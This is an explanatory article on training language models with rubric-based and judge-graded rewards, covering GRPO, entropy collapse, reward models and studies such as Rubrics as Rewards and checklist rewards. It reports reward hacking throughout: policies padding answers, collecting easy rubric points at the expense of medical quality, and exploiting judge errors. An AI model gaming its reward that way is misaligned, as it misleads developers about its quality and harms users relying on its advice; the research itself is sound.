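# Rubric-based rewards for language-model training: pairwise judging, criteria decomposition and reward hacking

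## How a language model is trained on grades

Rubric-based reward is a method of training language models. A second model grades the answers of the model being trained against a list of written criteria, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers use it for answers that no program can check, such as advice to a patient, a research report or a piece of fiction. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and learns to favor actions that earn higher rewards.

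Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing, and then often on examples of good conversations. In both stages the model learns by imitating existing text. In reinforcement learning, it instead writes its own answers and receives only a grade for each. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, argues that the design of the reward therefore shapes what a model learns and how well it generalizes.

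Training on grades has two recurring problems. The model can find answers that score well without being better, and its answers tend to become more similar as training goes on. Some researchers have started to change the criteria during training, and one argument for this is that it keeps the answers varied.

### The policy and its rollouts

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The software draws a token at random according to the policy's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A complete answer drawn during training is a *rollout*. Because the draws are random, the same prompt usually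 yields a different rollout each time.

The reward often comes only at the end of a response, as a single number for several hundred words. That number does not show which words raised or lowered it. It also means little on its own, since 0.6 might be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with the second problem by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. It was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead draws several rollouts for each prompt, called a *group*, and uses their average reward as the estimate. A rollout's *advantage* is how far its reward lies above or below that average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement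 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to its peers. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.

Suppose the prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet. The policy writes four answers, and a grader gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the average, 0.4, gives advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. Training then makes the tokens of the best answer slightly more likely, given the text before them, and the tokens of the worst slightly less likely. The two middle answers contribute nothing. If all four answers had received the same score, whether 0.4 or 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

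DeepSeekMath's version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The effect is easiest to see in numbers:

| Rewards in the group | Reward minus average | After division by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.41 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |

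The division makes a gap of 0.01 count as much as a gap of 0.2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps only the subtraction. The paper used mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and a small spread means that nearly all rollouts succeeded or nearly all failed. The concern is, if anything, greater with graded answers, because a gap of 0.01 may be just noise in the grading.

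The same paper found a second distortion in GRPO's original formula, which averages over the tokens of each answer. A long bad answer is penalized less per token than a short bad one, so the policy learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. Removing the two normalizing steps made wrong answers substantially shorter. Answers can therefore grow longer during training because of the update formula alone, even if the grader does not favor long answers.

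Groups with equal rewards are common in practice. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong report in *DAPO* (2025) that the share of prompts the policy always solved kept growing during training, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the update. They began discarding prompts that the policy always or never solved and drawing others until the batch was full. This change, the last they added to their system, raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Hard prompts can also fail to produce a useful update. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, hard prompts gave a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

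When a reward combines several criteria, a criterion that every rollout in a group meets adds the same amount to every reward. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average reward. The criterion has then reached *saturation*, meaning that it no longer distinguishes one answer from another, though it may still describe something important.

### Policy entropy

GRPO needs rollouts that differ, and researchers track how much they are likely to differ with a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a choice is −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 90/10 choice 0.33, a 99/1 choice about 0.06, and a certain choice zero. *Policy entropy* is the average of this number over the tokens of the policy's answers to a set of prompts, as *Understanding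 and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it. (RLVR, which recurs in this literature, stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: training on answers that a program can check.)

Reinforcing successful answers tends to lower entropy because the policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, and each success raises that probability further. As the rollouts become more alike, their advantages distinguish them less and training stagnates. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) makes this point about GRPO in particular.

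A steep fall of this kind is called *entropy collapse*. The DAPO researchers saw it in their first runs, where the answers in some groups were nearly identical. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Answers were less varied when entropy was lower. With the unmodified objective, accuracy on competition problems rose fast and then levelled off. With an added term that held entropy near its starting value, accuracy kept climbing and ended higher.

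Higher entropy does not reliably indicate better performance. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and a policy that picked its words at random would have the highest entropy. They also found that ordinary training settings affect entropy. GRPO limits how far one update may change a token's probability, and when they relaxed the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stopped collapsing and rose. More updates on the same batch of rollouts amplified the existing trend, and less varied training problems mostly lowered entropy. A comparison must hold these settings fixed to show that a changing objective keeps entropy up.

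### Programmatic checks and reward models

The simplest trustworthy source of reward is a program that checks the model's output. For code, the program runs tests. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. DAPO, for example, gives +1 for a match and −1 for anything else. Competition answers include fractions, roots and formulas, which software parses unreliably, so DAPO used a language model to rewrite problems so that their answers were whole numbers. Where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

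Medical advice can't be graded by checking it against a single correct answer. A good reply to a worried patient depends on what it includes and leaves out, how it conveys uncertainty, and whether it asks the right question back. Two good replies may share hardly a sentence. A research report can be accurate throughout and still miss the point, and a story has no correct ending to compare with. Developers can write a reference answer and measure how much a response overlaps with it, but Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, that these scores correlate poorly with human preferences, since an answer can differ from the reference without being worse.

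The older solution is to learn the reward from people's choices. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. After many such comparisons the developer trains a *reward model*, usually itself a modified language model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) built its reward model in this way from GPT-3. The link between the number and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

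P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r_i and r_j are the two answers' scores. When the scores are equal, the model predicts that each answer has an even chance of winning. It gives an answer that leads by 1 a 73 percent chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

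The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. This suits GRPO, which also uses only relative scores.

The choices are noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated annotators who chose with exactly these probabilities, and 33.6 percent of their 300,000 labels differed from those that noise-free scoring would have given. Wolfe adds that reward models need large amounts of preference data, combine every aspect of quality into one preference, and can come to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

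### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. It doesn't require intent. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, they get positive advantages, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a classic study from OpenAI, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimizes against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so Gao et al. replaced the human with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded both the proxy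 and gold scores.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the gold curves. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. For best-of-n, the gold score follows d(α − βd), where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully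 predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Simple random error in the proxy can explain why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky error. Half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors did not follow a bell curve, or optimization was reaching answers on which the proxy differs systematically from true quality.

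Larger reward models and more data both helped, but with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. The peak came at nearly the same distance for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did no more than stopping early would have done, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

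The experiment is limited because no human scored the answers. It measures how a small network's judgment diverges from a larger one's. Extending the result to human judgment relies on an analogy, which I think is fairly good, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

The follow-up by Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much extra data helps. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, would therefore increase the gain by only about 40 percent. The prediction closely fit the results for their smallest proxy, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), but log M fit almost as well at 0.990. Growth in proportion to M fit much worse, at 0.571. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training to future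 work. If the relationship also holds there, collecting more preferences can postpone over-optimization, but each further delay will take a much larger increase in data.

Another response is to change the reward during training. DeepSeekMath tried further training the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10 percent of older data. The paper's reason was that an old reward model might no longer be able to supervise the policy after it has changed.

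### Judges, rubrics and HealthBench

A *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, is a language model that a developer prompts to grade answers. It needs no preference data of its own, and the developer can change the grading criteria by editing the prompt. In *absolute grading*, also called pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5. In *pairwise grading*, it compares two answers and picks the better one.

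Judges have known biases. According to Wolfe, they favor answers in a certain position, longer answers, and text they produced themselves, and they have trouble grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Another bias, giving mostly the same score, is particularly damaging under GRPO. If a judge gives nearly every answer 3 out of 5, many groups have equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. Showing each pair in both orders or polling several judges can reduce some of these biases but takes more computation.

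A *rubric* limits the judge's discretion by listing written criteria, often with weights. The judge usually decides whether the answer meets each *criterion*, and then a formula or the judge itself combines the verdicts into one reward. Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to make grading more reliable and so reduce reward hacking. That is plausible, but the policy can still learn to exploit anything the judge misreads. To detect this, experimenters also score the policy with a *reference judge*, which serves the same purpose as the gold model. It is a stronger model or a panel of models that has no part in the training. Experimenters look for the point where its scores diverge from the training judge's.

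The best-known rubrics in medicine belong to HealthBench, an OpenAI test made up of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with weighted criteria for what a reply should earn or lose credit for. A criterion might ask whether the reply tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Several research groups use HealthBench to find out whether training on rubrics has worked, but because a language model does the marking, a policy that has learned to satisfy judges in general could score higher without giving better advice.

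## Training on a weighted checklist (Rubrics as Rewards)

OpenAI made HealthBench's rubrics to test finished models, whereas Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the AI data company Scale AI used rubrics as the training reward itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, each with its own checklist. They wanted to know whether a checklist makes a better reward than one overall score from the same judge. They posted a preprint in July 2025, revised it that October, and published the paper in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Some results in the published paper differ from those in the first preprint.

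### How a model writes the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics by hand, which would be expensive for 40,000 questions. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write the criteria instead. The writing model received the question and a *reference answer*, which came from a human expert or a stronger model and stood in for expert guidance. They instructed the model to write 7 to 20 criteria, depending on the question's complexity. A judge without medical knowledge had to be able to apply each criterion without looking anything up. "Names the right scan" would fail because the judge would need to know which scan is right.

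The writing model also gave each criterion one of four labels, and each label had a fixed weight in training:

| Label | What it marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | A fact or safety check without which the answer is invalid | 1.0 |
| Important | Reasoning or completeness that matters a great deal | 0.7 |
| Optional | Extra depth or a helpful style | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A mistake or omission that is common for this question | 0.9 (0.8 in the first preprint) |

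The rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question in both subjects, close to the minimum the instructions allowed. In the medical set, 31 percent of the criteria are Essential, 34 percent Important, 22 percent Optional and 13 percent Pitfall.

In one example from the paper, a 65-kilogram man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is calculated as 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The two Essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three Important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's own data. An Optional criterion covers what the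 test results mean, and a Pitfall criterion covers the risk of overcorrection.

Nearly all of this comes from the reference answer, so an error there becomes an error in the reward. If 150 were the wrong dose, an answer that gave the correct dose would fail an Essential criterion.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

A rubric produces many verdicts, but GRPO needs one number for each answer. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of getting it.

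In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a Pitfall, c_j is 1 when the answer avoids the mistake. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward that developers use for mathematics.

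Take the earlier question about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure tablet, with an invented rubric of five criteria and two invented answers:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the tablet's effect | Essential | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Warns that some blood-pressure drugs combined with ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | Important | 0.7 | met | met |
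| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor before taking it for more than a few days | Important | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | Optional | 0.3 | missed | met |
| Avoids calling ibuprofen safe for everyone because it needs no prescription | Pitfall | 0.9 | met | met |

The weights add up to 3.6. Answer A scores 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, so its reward is 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. If it had also called ibuprofen safe for everyone, its reward would have been 1.7/3.6, or 0.47.

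Answer B never explains the main problem, yet it also scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.6 and gets the same reward. The "Essential" label means that an answer missing that criterion is invalid, but in the sum, meeting an Important and an Optional criterion fully makes up for the miss. If both answers were in the same group, GRPO would not favor A over B.

Other rubrics give mistakes a negative weight. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, subtracts penalties from the sum and divides by the positive weights only. Answer A would then score 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, and an empty reply would score 0. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, an empty reply scores 0.25 because it avoids the mistake. When no total is negative, the two scores differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO cancels both if it divides by the spread. Autorubric raises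 negative totals to zero, so several bad answers can tie even if some are worse than others.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge decides how much each criterion should count for the question. It could rate answer B well below answer A because B leaves out the main point, but the output would not show that reason.

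Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criteria an answer missed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that verdicts on two answers can be converted into a preference between them, but the verdicts can't be recovered from the preference. Explicit aggregation also allows finer distinctions, because five yes-or-no verdicts have 32 possible combinations, while a rating from 1 to 10 has only ten values, so 16 answers rated this way must include ties.

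### Results in medicine and science

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that had not been instruction-tuned. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy for 300 steps. Each run used one machine with eight GPUs.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the rubrics with three simpler rewards. In the simplest, the judge saw only the question and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 10 (a Likert rating). In the second, the judge also saw the reference answer and rated the policy's answer against it. The third was an explicit sum over the same four criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness.

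Gunjal and colleagues tested medical training on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and scientific training on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the ICLR version, they report that the best rubric reward beat plain ratings by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. In the first preprint, the figures were 28 and 13 percent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 25 to 32 points is a 28 percent gain.

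The first preprint also gave exact scores for each reward, which show how the two kinds of aggregation compared:

| Reward during training | HealthBench (1,000 conversations) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B as released) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Plain rating, 1 to 10 | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria, summed | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
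| Explicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation did best in both subjects. Explicit aggregation beat the plain rating in medicine but fell below it in science. The science scores are noisy, though. For most trained policies, the standard deviation over four test runs was 2 to 5 points, about as large as the differences between the rewards. I would not conclude much from the science scores, especially since the headline gain fell from 13 to 7 percent in the later version. The medical results are clearer. The generic criteria did no better than the plain rating, so breaking quality into parts did not help unless the criteria were specific to the question.

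In medicine, rating against a reference answer scored 31.6, nearly matching the best rubric's 31.9. Most of the improvement over a plain rating therefore didn't require a rubric, only showing the judge the answer the rubric came from.

### Why the single rating beat the sum

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. Their later tests on HealthBench also cast doubt on the weights. A policy trained with full rubrics scored 37.2 percent, and one trained on rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8. Removing the Pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2, but keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9, so having more criteria seems to have helped.

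*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found a similar result for grading without training. With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, neither changing the weighting nor changing the grouping gave a consistent improvement.

The Pitfalls may have failed because, as Gunjal and colleagues say, it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make. Another possible reason is how the Pitfalls were worded. The writing model was instructed to start each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so the text describes the mistake. The formula works as intended only if meeting a criterion means avoiding the mistake. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, has a Pitfall of the form "does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would mark it as met when an answer left out the risks, and the sum would reward the omission. A judge that sees the whole rubric can infer the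 line's purpose from its label. This could explain part of the gap between explicit and implicit aggregation, though nobody has tested it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the sum more directly by training Qwen3-4B, another Alibaba model, on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

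The paper attributes much of this to the problem in the ibuprofen example. When every criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, a reminder to drink water can add as much as the right decision about an emergency, and the reminder is far easier to write. A policy that collects these easy points is reward hacking. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the criteria's exact wording and changed only how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss. Grouping the criteria, and counting a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third.

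In the ibuprofen example, suppose the Essential criterion and the kidney warning form one group with a weight of 1.7. Answer B meets only the warning, so it loses the whole 1.7 and its reward drops from 0.72 to 1.9/3.6, or 0.53. Answer A keeps 0.72, so the two answers no longer tie. Grouping reduces the problem but does not remove it, because answers can still make up for a failed group with points from another group. Implicit aggregation does not remove it either, since more than half of the loss remained.

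Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score, often the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes how this can make criteria with equal weights count unequally. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.05 to answers that miss it, but 0.65 and 0.35 for another criterion. The judge separates good answers from bad correctly on both, but meeting the first criterion adds 0.9 to the sum and meeting the second adds only 0.3, so the first counts three times as much.

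### What smaller judges gained

A rubric could help a weak judge more than a strong one, because it supplies knowledge that the weak judge lacks. Gunjal and colleagues first tested this without training a policy. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each, for example by leaving out a warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that each new version was worse. Judges from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with o3-mini, rated the answers from 1 to 10. At every size, judges with a rubric gave the better answer the higher rating more often than judges without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

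They then trained policies with different judges and measured the HealthBench score:

| Judge | Implicit rubric reward | Plain rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | +4.7 |

The 7B judge gained the most from a rubric, and with one it produced a better policy than GPT-4o-mini did without one. Using the 7B judge could save a lot of money, since the judge grades every answer in training. But the 14B judge gained almost nothing, and with rubrics it did worse than the 7B judge. The results support using a rubric with a small judge, but they do not show that the benefit shrinks steadily as judges get larger.

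### Checklists against trained reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other ways of prompting a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether criteria can replace a trained reward model, using everyday requests to chatbots. Much of the work took place at Apple.

Their checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, and an acceptable answer must get a yes on all of them. They tried two ways of extracting the questions from an instruction, neither of which requires a human to write or label anything. The first is to ask a model for a checklist directly, but the result tends to repeat the instruction in pieces. In the second, four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the instruction, with varying success. A model with 72 billion parameters then looks at the answers and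 lists the ways an answer could go wrong, rating the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the failure-based checklist 56 percent of the time and the direct one 38 percent. On 500 instructions, GPT-4o chose the failure-based checklist 51 percent of the time and the direct one 41 percent. The researchers found the failure-based checklists more comprehensive than the direct ones, but GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive.

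Viswanathan and colleagues made failure-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They turned them into training data in four steps:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did so 25 times, and the software took the average. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, its result (0 or 100) was averaged with the judge's score.
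3. A weighted average over the items gave each answer its total. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, since nearly equal answers teach little.
4. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike GRPO, DPO as used here works on a fixed set of answers. The policy gets no grades for new answers it writes during training, so it has less opportunity to learn what a judge overlooks. Even so, models in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct reply without irrelevant material.

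For comparison, they chose the pairs with two trained reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. In one version, the judge rated four fixed qualities from 1 to 5, following an earlier dataset called UltraFeedback. In the other, it gave 25 overall scores from 0 to 100.

Three of the five benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions. IFEval covers requirements that a program can check, such as format, while InFoBench and FollowBench include more open-ended ones. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare a model's answers to general prompts with those of another model.

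| Source of the training pairs | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
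| Judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks. Skywork and ArmoRM improved it on InFoBench but worsened it on IFEval and FollowBench. Skywork beat the checklist on the two general benchmarks, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad. In this experiment, checklists were better for teaching a model to follow specific instructions, but the best reward model did more to make its general answers appealing.

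The comparison with reward models also doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, because the checklist judge was much larger than either reward model. The last two rows of the table avoid this problem by using the same judge and the same 25 samples, with and without a checklist. Training without the checklist left the model worse than before on all five benchmarks. Part of the checklist's advantage came from the programs, but a checklist version without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench, above both the starting model and the model trained on the judge's overall score.

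An example from the training data shows how an overall score can fail. A user asks for a short greeting in Spanish. One answer is correct, and the other is a jumble of several languages. The judge without a checklist gave both 100. When it scored them on whether the text was an accurate translation in Spanish, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The largest gains on FollowBench came from requirements about content, such as including the effect of inflation in an answer about interest rates. The model met every constraint on 66.4 percent of these tasks, up from 60.0 percent, while with Skywork the share fell to 52.8 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists lead a model to attend to the whole instruction.

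The results depended on the method used to write the checklists and on the starting model. With direct extraction, the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed under the strict measure fell from 72.5 to 69.5 percent, while with the failure-based method it was 72.6 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but imitating WildChat answers raised it to 55.8. The conference version reports gains for two models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

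The checklist was a weaker grader than the reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a grader picks the better of two answers. It scored 88.5 on reasoning, against 98.1 for Skywork and 97.3 for ArmoRM, and 71.4 on safety, where both reward models scored above 90. A high score on this test evidently does not guarantee useful training pairs. The low safety score is still a reason for caution, and Viswanathan and colleagues do not propose checklists as a substitute for safety training.

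Grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight H100 graphics processors with 25 scores per item, compared with roughly three hours for training. Using five scores per item cut the grading time by more than half, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

Criteria can replace a trained reward model for some purposes, but they can also be used with one. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, derive criteria by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones, then train reward models that grade with such criteria.

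### Criteria and grades from other models

No expert wrote the criteria used in either experiment. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much their rubrics depended on reference answers. Policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9 percent on HealthBench when o3-mini wrote them with reference answers, and 32.4 percent when it wrote them without. Among rubrics written without references, GPT-4o's led to the highest score, 34.2 percent. The size of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Rubrics from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters led to a score of 32.7 percent, compared with 31.9 percent for one with 7 billion.

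Rubrics written without reference answers still seem to help. In the first preprint's comparison of ways to write rubrics for HealthBench questions, a plain rating scored 23.9 percent. The figures come from different versions of the paper, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A reference answer does not always contain enough information for a rubric. In the paper's scientific example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is one sentence that names ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so the model that wrote the rubric had to supply most of their content. The question also contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model copied the word into a criterion labelled Important, so an answer had to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility to get full marks.

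Checklists based on failures don't need a reference, but they may miss mistakes that none of the small models producing the candidate answers makes. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* instead takes criteria from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, which gives them a basis outside any model's answer, at least for subjects with good documents. The judge sees the source material, but the policy does not.

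The benchmark gains, including those on HealthBench, also depend heavily on models as graders. The results on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, and IFEval, which is checked by programs, are harder to dispute. Those gains are modest, at 7 percent over the plain rating for Gunjal and colleagues and 1.3 points for Viswanathan and colleagues. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* offers some further evidence of this kind. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that did not come from its training documents.

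Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often judges get individual criteria wrong. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, grade university chemistry answers that teaching staff had already graded against yes-or-no criteria. The model agreed with the staff on 78.0 percent of 819 decisions, and on 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples. On research reports written by AI systems, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other on 78.5 percent of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

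The two judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15 percent of those about listing things or going into depth. A policy trained on such verdicts would get a more reliable signal about which points to include than about the quality of its analysis.

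## Ranking answers against each other (ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO)

A judge may be able to tell which of two answers is better even when it can't reliably score either one. Such comparisons are enough for GRPO, because it rewards an answer for beating its group's average, however high or low that average is. Several research teams have therefore replaced scores with pairwise grading. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons, since a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs.

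### How absolute scores fail on long answers

A research report or a travel plan can be good or bad in many ways, and a judge that grades each answer separately must reduce them all to one number. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that such numbers are poorly calibrated. A 7 on one question may reflect a different level of quality than a 7 on another, and its meaning may drift during training. GRPO cancels any error that all answers to a question share, but not errors that vary between answers.

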